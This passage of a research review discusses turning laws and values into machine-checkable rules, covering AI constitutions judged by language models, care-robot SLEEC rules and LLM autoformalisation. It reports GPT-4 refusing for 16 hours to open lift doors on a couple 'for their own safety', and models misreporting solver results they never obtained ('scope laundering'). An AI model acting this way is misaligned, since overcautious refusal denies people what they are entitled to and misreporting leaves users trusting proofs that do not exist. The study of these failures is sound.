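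Translating the text also exposed things its drafters had left out. The Act does not state exactly when a person becomes a citizen, so the team assumed the date of birth, or for an abandoned baby the date of discovery. A later section allowed children to become legitimate when their parents married, so the team had to change "parent" to "parent on a date" in every rule that used it. The team revised its rules by trial and error throughout, and saw no other way to formalise an existing law.

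Unknown facts caused the most trouble. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". In the most obvious Prolog translation, failing to prove that an unknown parent qualifies counts as showing that the parent does not, so the baby is not a citizen, which is the opposite of the intended result. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program put such questions to the user. They also noticed that the Act has no provision for withdrawing the original conclusion, which would be necessary if the parents turned up later and neither qualified.

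People still had to judge whether an applicant was "of good character" or knew enough English. For such terms, the program gave conditional answers, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The team handled official discretion similarly. Where a minister may extend a limit from twelve months to six years, they wrote a second rule that applies only if the minister has decided to do so.

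The hotel could copy this approach by leaving "good reason" undefined and having the robot call the night manager. It would still gain a precise rule about times and rooms. But the approach works only if the vague terms come in at the end, as "good character" does. In "cooperate with the other guests", nearly everything depends on the vague word "cooperate".

### Linking prose to code

Sergot and colleagues kept their rules close to the wording of the Act so that people could compare the two and update the program when the law changed. Arnold and Lieberman want programming tools to maintain such links between ordinary language and code. They argue that current tools force programmers to commit to a formal way of thinking too early and keep no record of what the code was for.

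The prototype Zones lets a programmer attach a plain-English statement of purpose to a piece of code. If the programmer fills in only the purpose, Zones searches for code that might achieve it. If the programmer fills in only the code, Zones is meant to suggest a purpose, though the published illustration simulates this function. Zones learns from past searches how people describe what code does.

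In the hotel, such a tool could keep "do not disturb people without good reason" linked to the rule about knocking. An engineer who later adds a vacuum cleaner to the robot would see from the original sentence that the rule doesn't cover the vacuum's noise. The link would give people a chance to notice such gaps, but it wouldn't prove that the code serves its purpose.

### Measuring disagreement about AI principles

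AI developers often stop at the first or second stage and govern their models by principles written in ordinary prose. In constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises answers using a randomly chosen principle. A model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its choices guide further training. The trained model therefore learns whichever interpretation of the principle the judging model applied.

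He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the risk with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm. They asked GPT-4 to run a lift under these laws during a deadly epidemic. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 shut them in for their own safety, and in the printed dialogue it still refuses to open the doors after 16 hours.

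To measure ambiguity, they give the same rule and conversation to a panel of interpreters, each of whom judges whether the AI's answer complies. If *P*(*y*) is the share of the panel that gives judgment *y*, the disagreement is the entropy

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*).

With five interpreters and yes-or-no judgments, *D* is 0 if all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

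The first panel, five openly available language models, judged conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with AI, against 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution by the AI company Anthropic. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of a sample of 1,000 conversations. Disagreement was most common, at 94 percent of conversations, for the rule that a response must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment. One likely reason is that most answers have nothing to do with equality, and it's unclear from the rule whether an answer about pasta, for example, breaks it by not mentioning the subject.

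### Telling the judges how to read

Courts limit this kind of disagreement partly through canons, traditional instructions for reading legal texts. He and colleagues turned twelve canons into prompts and tested each on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. The rules concerned equality, desiring only humanity's benefit, preferring human control, making few assumptions about the user, and caution. The table shows the average entropy for each rule, with the average across all five in the last column.

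| Instruction to the judges | Equality | Benefit | Control | Assumptions | Caution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Give every word some effect | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Treat what a list omits as excluded | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Read the rule as a whole | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
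| Make the parts compatible | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Give a repeated word one meaning | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Use everyday meanings | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Follow the plain words, not the purpose | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Follow the grammar | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Follow the purpose, even against the words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
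| Prefer specific parts to general ones | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Don't stretch the rule to cases it omits | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Apply general words broadly | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations, but usually by a modest amount, and no instruction worked best for every rule. The opposite instructions to follow the words and to follow the purpose reduced disagreement by almost the same amount on average. The judges seem to have agreed more because they were all reading the same way, whether or not it was a good way.

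Some instructions also created new disputes. For the rule about humanity's benefit, eleven of the twelve instructions raised entropy where the judges had agreed and lowered it where they had differed, and the average rise per conversation was larger than the average fall. Overall average entropy still fell because the judges had agreed in only about 14 percent of conversations.

### Rewriting the rules

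The other remedy is to change the rule. He and colleagues used a single model as the judge and gave it each of the twelve instructions in turn to get twelve readings. They chose the five rules on which these readings differed most. Ideally, a rewritten rule would minimise disagreement in the worst case, with a penalty for straying from the original. In practice, the researchers averaged disagreement over small sets of hard conversations, in which at least four of the twelve readings differed from the rest.

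They tried two methods. In the first, a smaller model sees the rule and three hard conversations and writes ten revisions. The judge tests them all, and the revision with the lowest average entropy goes into the next round. The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round improves the average by less than 0.01. In the second method, the smaller model learns to revise by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

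0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (similarity to the original text).

The table shows the best revisions that most human reviewers accepted, with shortened wording and the average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
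| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions look far larger than those from the canons, but the two experiments used different rules and panels. Twelve readings by one model may be easier to reconcile than readings by five models.

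### Agreement and correctness

The first revision replaces a duty to oppose torture with a ban on supporting it. An answer about pasta clearly satisfies the new rule, but whether it satisfied the old one was debatable. Much of the drop in entropy may come from this change, since most everyday conversations have nothing to do with torture. In the extreme case, the rule "Your response must contain at least one word" would bring entropy close to zero without protecting anyone.

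He and colleagues checked for this danger by asking seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the meaning. Reviewers scored a revision 1 if it mostly kept the meaning, −1 if it changed it significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The revised torture rule averaged 0.43. The first method did much worse, turning the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which scored −0.86. The similarity term in the second method helps, but it counts changed characters, so it can miss a large change in meaning from a small edit, such as adding "not" to a sentence.

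Low entropy therefore shows that a rule is clear to the panel, but the paper acknowledges that the panel may not read the rule as its writer intended. If all twelve readings share a mistake, the measure can't detect it. A developer could test for this by having the rule's writer decide some cases beforehand and checking how often the panel reaches the same answers.

Lawmakers sometimes leave a text ambiguous on purpose. Legislators who disagree about a policy may all vote for a vague text because each hopes their own reading will prevail. A broad standard can also adapt to cases nobody foresaw, such as the hotel's burst pipe, which is useful given the open texture of ordinary words. He and colleagues accept both reasons but think ambiguity is riskier in AI training, which has no appeal courts or binding precedents to settle disputes. The pipelines they describe do lack both, but that is as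 much a reason to add them as to remove the ambiguity.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how a language model that settles the meaning of a disputed legal term can present one evaluative reading as if it were a fact about usage and omit the alternatives. A judge would normally compare rival definitions and justify choosing one. The same problem could arise with rewritten rules. Someone who reads only the ban on promoting torture would not know that there was once a duty to oppose it, so publishing the original next to the revision would help.

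### Longer documents and whole sets of rules

Newer studies have tested the documents that developers publish. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. Five OpenAI models all broke the Spec in 9.7 percent of the cases where their answers differed strongly, compared with 0.7 percent where they differed little. In some of these cases, the Spec's rules contradicted each other, so that helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

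Three leading models also judged whether 5,000 answers complied with the Spec. Pairs of judges agreed 68 to 77 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent expected by chance. In one case, a parent asked for a home science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the course because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disputes to find the passages that need clearer definitions or more examples.

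More detail doesn't remove every dispute. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three frontier models used a detailed constitution to label conversations and still disagreed 191 times. Most of the cases the researchers checked by hand were ambiguous. Each model cited a different provision of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

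He and colleagues tested one rule at a time, but real documents contain dozens. In November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, gave six judge models 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec (*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*). If breaking any rule counts as violating the whole set, a judge that finds an answer breaks one rule should also find that it violates the set. In one case, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

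Judges contradicted themselves in this way in roughly 10 to 30 percent of cases with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57. Part of the increase could be noise. If a judge wrongly flagged a harmless answer 1 percent of the time on each rule, independently, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44 percent of cases. But noise does not explain why the judges were consistently more lenient on individual rules when they saw the full set. Some of the largest shifts were in style rules, such as being concise, but judges also applied some of the Spec's most important rules more leniently.

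Training one judge to be consistent cut its rate of contradictions from 71 to 38 percent. Two rewritten sets of rules removed the contradiction in 18 and 21 percent of test cases and introduced a new one in 4 percent. Both sets stated which rules take priority and added exemptions, matters the judges had otherwise been deciding on their own.

Developers can also explain a rule instead of tightening it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents a document that explains the company's intentions and the reasons for them. He and colleagues had found that earlier constitutions lacked a counterpart to the records of debate that help courts interpret a law, and this document supplies one. The judges in their study did not agree much more when told to follow a rule's purpose, but they had to guess the purpose, so a written one may help more.

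Examples can also guide a reader, provided they include difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answer in many of the Spec's new examples, so they give little guidance on hard choices. In the hotel, "knock if the building is on fire" would be one such example. The robot's designers would learn more from an example showing what to do about a dripping tap at three in the morning.

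## How are values turned into rules that a machine can check?

A value such as autonomy is further from anything a robot can sense or do than the hotel manager's sentence about disturbing people, so turning it into a rule takes more steps. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-stage process: list what the machine can do, write the rules, check the rules for faults, build the machine, and verify that it follows them. The paper calls these SLEEC rules, after the five kinds of norm in its title. Its example is ALMI, a prototype care robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

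### From autonomy to a rule

The designers begin by listing the robot's capabilities. Some are events, which happen at an instant, such as HumanOnFloor or CallEmergencySupport. Others are measures, which the robot can look up when needed, such as userOccupied. The ALMI team worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona and chose two tasks: helping to cook pasta, and calling for help after a fall or a fire. Thinking about norms at this stage can change the list. A camera that detects falls also films visitors, which raises a privacy question, and a robot that should respect autonomy needs a way to find out what the user wants.

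Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others then write the rules. They choose an observable proxy for each principle and match that proxy to a capability.

| Step | Result for the care robot |
|---|---|
| Principle | Respect the user's autonomy |
| Proxy | Ask whether the user assents to a call for help |
| Capability | humanAssents, which relies on voice recognition |
| Basic rule | when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |
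| Exception | unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

The rule has a trigger (a person on the floor), a response (calling emergency support), a deadline (four minutes) and an exception, which Calinescu and colleagues call a defeater. Under the exception, if the user does not assent, the robot must refrain from calling emergency support for four minutes. The example has two other rules. At mealtimes, the robot must inform the user within ten minutes, or remind them later if they are occupied. When the smoke alarm sounds, it must call emergency support within two minutes.

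The rule leaves out much of what autonomy means. A person with a cognitive impairment may say no because they are confused, and the proxy counts this as a considered refusal. Someone may want the robot to call their daughter instead of an ambulance, but the rule doesn't cover that preference. After the four minutes, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, although a refusal presumably still matters after five.

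### A fall and a fire

Before a program can check the rules for faults, each word in the rule language needs an exact meaning. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines "within" so that a period includes both its first and its last moment. Suppose Ana falls at minute 0 and does not agree to a call. The fall rule then forbids calling from minute 0 through minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute *a*, the smoke rule requires a call at some point from minute *a* through minute *a* + 2. The robot can obey both rules only if part of that period comes after minute 4, so *a* must be greater than 2.

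| Smoke alarm sounds at | Robot must call between | Robot must not call between | Can it obey both rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 4 | No |
| Minute 1 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 4 | No |
| Minute 2 | 2 and 4 | 0 and 4 | No |
| Minute 3 | 3 and 5 | 0 and 4 | Yes, by calling after minute 4 |
| Minute 5 | 5 and 7 | 0 and 4 | Yes |

The rules therefore conflict whenever the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. (Calinescu and colleagues say in their prose that the ban and the period of conflict both last three minutes. This does not match the rule they print, and a three-minute ban would cause a conflict only in the first minute.) The table also shows that rules can lead to bad behaviour even when they do not conflict. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot obeys both rules by leaving Ana on the floor of a burning house for another minute.

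Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. If the alarm then sounds at minute 0, the robot can call just after minute 1 and still meet its deadline. But a conflict remains if the alarm sounds first, say 90 seconds before the fall, and the robot has not called by the time of the fall. Its deadline is then 30 seconds after the fall, when the ban is still in force. The robot could avoid this by calling as soon as it hears the alarm, but the smoke rule doesn't require that.

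The shorter ban also weakens Ana's refusal when there is no fire, because the robot can still call after a minute. An exception for smoke alarms would solve the problem and restrict her autonomy less. When describing the finished robot, Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority over a refusal, but their revised rule does not include this priority.

Feng and colleagues' exact definitions evaluate a rule's conditions at the moment of its trigger, which is easy to miss in the English version. Taken literally, this means the robot must know whether Ana assents at the instant it detects her on the floor, before it could have asked. If she changes her mind a minute later, the ban stays in force.

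### Four kinds of fault

The checkers test for four faults. Feng and colleagues define each fault using histories, which are lists of events and measurements with their times. A history is permitted if it obeys every rule.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot can reach a situation, without having broken any rule, from which every continuation breaks one. | Ana falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. |
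| Redundancy | Removing the rule would not permit any new histories. | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Two others already require it to give a signal on request and to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. |
| Insufficiency | Some permitted history contains a harm that people want to prevent. | "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed" does not stop the robot from opening them on an undressed user. |
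| Over-restrictiveness | No permitted history contains something that people want the robot to do. | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it can never stay with the user for 30 minutes. |

The curtain rule is insufficient because its exception only cancels the duty to open the curtains. As in deontic logic, cancelling that duty does not create a duty to keep them closed.

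The fall rule is too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot is not allowed to call for help during the first four minutes, when that person may need it most. Calinescu and colleagues therefore add a measure, userResponsive, and apply the ban only to people who respond but do not assent. The designers must then return to the first stage, because the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising a reply.

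No checker could have found this fault if nobody had written down that the robot should help unconscious people. A checker can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone, but to find insufficiency or over-restrictiveness it also needs lists of harms and purposes, which people have to supply. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper on the same rules, advises resolving conflicts before running the other checks. If two rules make it impossible to respond to some event without breaking a rule, no permitted history contains that event, so every further rule about it looks redundant.

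### Checking pairs of rules or the whole set

Calinescu and colleagues describe two methods of checking rules. One represents each rule as a process that advances in ticks of time. A program called a model checker then explores every sequence of steps that two such processes could take together. It reports a conflict if the two rules cannot always both be obeyed, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other.

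The other method translates all the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether a history with certain properties exists. To check whether the rules are too restrictive, for example, the solver searches for a history in which the robot obeys every rule and stays with a fallen user for 30 minutes. If there is none, the solver's proof shows which rules prevent it. This method can find faults that involve three or more rules. For example, comparing rules in pairs would miss that the curtain rule is redundant, because it follows from the two other rules together but from neither alone.

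Feng and colleagues tested the logical method on nine systems, including care robots and drones that look for diseased trees. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor, wrote 233 rules, which contained 62 faults. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes another example, in which a patient's consent settings change while a system is tracking their vital signs outdoors. The new settings forbid the tracking, but the system's purpose requires it to continue, so the controller cannot satisfy both.

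A diagnosis is useful only if the people who wrote the rules can understand it. Early versions of the tool listed every measurement at every moment, up to 31 values for one fault. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) removed the irrelevant values and gave the result to a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four resolved faults faster than with the older version. Part of the gain came from a better editor, and four people are too few to show how large the gain would be elsewhere. The new diagnoses helped less with insufficient rules when the tool suggested many rules to check, because users still had to read nearly all of them.

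### Building and verifying the robot

Once the rules have no known faults, engineers connect each event and measure to the robot's sensors and controls. They label training examples as obeying or violating the rules and add guardrails that block forbidden actions while the robot runs.

In the last stage, a program checks a model of the robot's behaviour against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues give an example in which engineers mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The program finds a sequence of events in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the task, and two more before it gets assent and calls for help. The rule allows four minutes, so the engineers have to change the design.

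This kind of verification applies to a model of the robot, and the model relies on assumptions. If the voice recognition mistakes "no" for "go", the robot will call an ambulance against Ana's wishes, but in the model it will not have broken the rule. Calinescu and colleagues also accept that the process may end without a robot, for example if the people involved cannot agree on the rules. They count this as a good outcome because it avoids deploying a machine that would violate people's norms.

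### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

A designer can also leave a robot's main program alone and add a separate program that monitors it. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built such a program for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and diet. One component turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "the room is too warm" for 26 degrees or more. Another works out which of nine rules apply. A third passes the resulting duties to the robot's main program, where they override its planned actions. People can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software.

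The enforcer produced the expected duties in all 750 simulated test cases. It took 76 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for reminding someone to eat. For much larger artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of their size, but the real rule sets in the literature are small enough that this does not matter. The enforcer's language also allows delays and deadlines, although the prototype on the humanoid robot does not implement them yet.

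The expected duties in those tests came from the same interpretation of the rules that the enforcer uses, so the tests could not show whether that interpretation is right. Under one rule, if patients are not ready to eat at mealtime, the robot reminds them to eat, unless they are asleep, in which case it wakes them gently. Under a further exception, it lets patients in REM sleep continue sleeping and informs a nurse. The last exception is for patients at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), for whom the robot alerts the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues translate the rule into classical logic, following *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023). In their formula, each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do too.

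| Patient who is not ready to eat | What the robot does under the formula |
|---|---|
| Awake, no risk of hypoglycaemia | Reminds the patient to eat |
| Awake, at risk | Reminds the patient to eat |
| In lighter sleep, at risk | Wakes the patient gently, and alerts the nurse if this fails for 5 minutes |
| In REM sleep, no risk | Leaves the patient asleep and informs the nurse |
| In REM sleep, at risk | Alerts the nurse |

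A doctor who read the English rule would probably expect the robot to alert the nurse about every patient at risk, but under the formula, it immediately alerts the nurse only about those in REM sleep. De Sanctis and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their rule about exercise, where the robot checks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient to continue. They say the robot's main program, rather than the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe problems.

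They also asked four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules to review the set. The reviewers disagreed about a rule that forbids sharing medical data without consent. Two thought it protects autonomy, but another thought it was a legal requirement, and the team labelled it as legal. The robot behaves the same way under either label, but if the law changed, someone might delete a rule that they believed had only a legal purpose.

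### Can language models write the formal rules?

People wrote all these rules by hand, which is slow. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) cites reports that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day. Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language, could greatly reduce the labour, and researchers have tried it on texts ranging from tax forms to privacy law.

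Tax forms are among the easiest texts to translate into code because they already reduce the law to numbered boxes and instructions. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn 26 US forms into programs, with one function for each box. One program is more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. Their method runs each program on sample returns with known answers, and the model rewrites only the functions for boxes that are wrong. They compared this with ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the whole program, and tested the results on other returns, written by accountants. The table gives the percentage of returns for the 2025 tax year with every evaluated box correct.

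| Model | No program, with web search | Program from a single attempt | After ordinary debugging | After box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | not reported | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not reported | 27.5 | 75 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | not reported | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95 |
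| Qwen 3.6 8B | not reported | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judging by the percentages, the first column probably covers about 50 returns and the others about 40, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, the best models clearly did better by writing a program and correcting it than by working out each return directly. Box-by-box repair helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, but three other models did better with ordinary debugging. A single mistake can also make many returns wrong. On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 got 91 percent of boxes right after repair but only 35 percent of returns, mainly because its refund formula was wrong.

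Contracts are harder because they rely on unwritten assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to decide whether a statement *H* follows from a clause *P* in a real non-disclosure agreement, contradicts it, or does neither. In logic, *H* follows if *P* and not-*H* cannot both be true. Under this definition, the researchers had to change 71 labels in the dataset from "follows" to "neither". For instance, one clause allows a recipient to use information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. Most readers would infer that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement, but this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

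The researchers had five models translate the clauses into first-order logic, a standard logic that can express "all" and "some", and ran the formulas through a solver called Z3. They also asked each model to work out the solver's answer itself from its own formulas. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Always choosing the most common label would score 48 percent.

| Model | Direct answer from the text | Model's own report of the solver's answer | Actual solver |
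|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

The models' reported answers were more accurate than the solver's, but they often differed from what the solver would find. Between 15 percent (GPT-OSS) and 53 percent (Qwen) of the time, a model gave a definite answer as if it came from the solver, when the solver actually returned "neither" or could not run the code. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. A user who wants the right answer might not mind, but someone who needs a formal proof would be relying on a proof that doesn't exist.

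Models also added premises that were not in the text. For a clause that required a party to return all materials on request, one translation included permissions and continuing obligations that were not in the clause. These models are fairly old or small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably write better code, but that would not settle which unstated assumptions a translator may add. The human annotators agreed on only 81 percent of the labels, and they mostly disagreed about whether a statement followed from the clause or needed an extra assumption.

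Privacy law adds rights, exceptions and several parties with different duties. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write short cases about the EU's data protection law, and rules made up of conditions and exceptions. Four other agents scored each result for realism, format, logic and law. Human reviewers then examined 120 of the 400 results that passed, choosing ones that seemed clear.

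Some of these were good. The law gives people a right to take their data to another company under certain conditions, and the agents correctly treated a company's refusal as a failure to respect the right, not as evidence that the right didn't exist. But in another case, an employer hired a health provider to examine its workers and then asked for their anxiety scores and medication records. The law lets health professionals process such data for occupational medicine, but the formal rule treated the provider and the employer as a single programme, so it wrongly allowed the employer's personnel department to use the records too.

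The rule was consistent and ran without errors. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the agents did well when a right depended on a list of explicit conditions. They did badly with absolute rights, which they sometimes weighed against other interests, and with violations that involve failing to do something. The paper does not report what share of the results was wrong. Each reviewer saw different cases, so it is unclear how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

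### A valid proof of the wrong rule

Language models have become very good at proving that programs meet formal specifications. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense while looking for a proof, because a small, reliable program checks each proof and rejects the invalid ones.

A proof checker verifies that a proof shows a system meets its specification, not that the specification matches what people wanted. If a model proves that a program cannot crash on inputs up to a certain size, the program might still crash on larger ones. Similarly, an engineer could give a valid proof that the care robot always obeys the original fall rule, even though that rule delays help for an unconscious person. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk comes from translating values into rules, a step that has no comparable checker.

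### Four ways to check a translation

One way to check that a formula matches the original rule is to translate it back into ordinary language. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, did this with 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A model translates a rule into first-order logic, translates the result back into English without seeing the original, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas ever differ. If they do, a model tries to find the first step that went wrong and repairs it. The repairs worked well when Claude made the diagnosis but not when GPT-5.2 did.

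The solver can still miss an error in the first translation. Suppose a law requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless it is on the other side of a divided road. If the first formula omits the exception, the English version will probably be "Drivers must stop for a school bus", and the second formula will match the first. The solver will then find no difference, though a person comparing the English version with the law would see the omission. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They used a separate language model to compare the two English texts, and found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning among rules that failed the solver's check as among those that passed. Passing is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a translation is faithful.

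Test cases can catch a missing exception if someone thinks of a case where it applies. The sample returns that Han and colleagues used for repairs covered 93 percent of the boxes on the 2025 forms, but only 44 percent of the branches, the paths a program can take depending on the taxpayer's situation. Even the larger final test covered only 73 percent of the branches, so a program could pass every case and still contain a wrong rule for an unusual family. The expected answers should also come from someone who has not seen the formal rule. If a nurse had written the mealtime cases for the rehabilitation robot, those cases might have exposed the problem with patients who are awake and at risk.

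Checkers can also compare independent translations. Han and colleagues took 50 boxes that Claude Opus 5.5 had translated and asked an AI coding agent either to prove each one equivalent to a reference program or to find an input on which they differed. The agent proved 43 equivalent. Claude had made errors in six of the other seven, and the last differed because of an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input, so this method can find mistakes in branches that no sample return reaches. But two translators may misread a text in the same way, especially if both are language models with similar training. In the health records case, all four checking agents had seen the faulty rule, and it still passed.

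Whether human review catches translation errors depends on what the reviewers look at. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four legal statements that a model from January 2024 translated into code. The person supervising the model accepted three translations that later proved wrong. One of them measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would give a distance of zero for a satellite 400 kilometres overhead. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a plausible-looking formula can still mislead a reader.

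People affected by a rule may find it easier to judge what the machine would do in a particular case than to judge the written rule. Instead of showing Ana the revised fall rule, a designer could tell her that if she falls and refuses help, the robot will wait a minute and may then call an ambulance anyway. She might object, or ask it to call her daughter first. Potential users helped to choose the care robot's tasks, but the published tests of SLEEC rules described here relied mostly on professionals and researchers. These professionals and researchers can say whether a rule is lawful or consistent, but they cannot say on Ana's behalf whether asking for her assent in this way respects her autonomy.

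## Can agents learn norms instead of being given definitions?

An agent could also learn a community's norms by watching its members, without anyone first writing the norms down as rules. A new carer in a nursing home learns most of the home's norms this way. Nobody tells her which armchair is Ana's, but the other residents stare when she sits in it, so she doesn't sit there again.

The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued for building AI that learns norms this way. In *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025), she criticises the two usual ways of telling an AI system what people want, training it on their preferences or giving it a written constitution. She thinks that anyone dropped into an unfamiliar community, at any place or time, could figure out what was acceptable there. She calls this ability normative competence and distinguishes it from knowing a list of norms.

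Norms differ between groups, change over time and are mostly unwritten. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that people take many norms for granted as simply the way things are done, so designers can't collect a complete list. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell add an argument from economics that no one can write a contract that covers every situation in which one party will act for another. Suppose a shop tells an AI agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability, and a local politician urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. The instructions don't cover this. A human buyer would rely on laws and norms outside the contract, and the AI would have to do the same.

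### A norm as a classification that people enforce

Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast define a norm as a shared classification of actions as acceptable or punishable, backed by enforcement. Ordinary members of the group punish violations, even when they are not the victims. Punishment can be anything that leaves the offender worse off, from a mocking remark to expulsion. The arrangement is an equilibrium if people avoid what others reliably punish and also have reason to keep punishing it. A learner can observe enforcement more easily than the expectations in Bicchieri's definition, which are invisible to an outsider.

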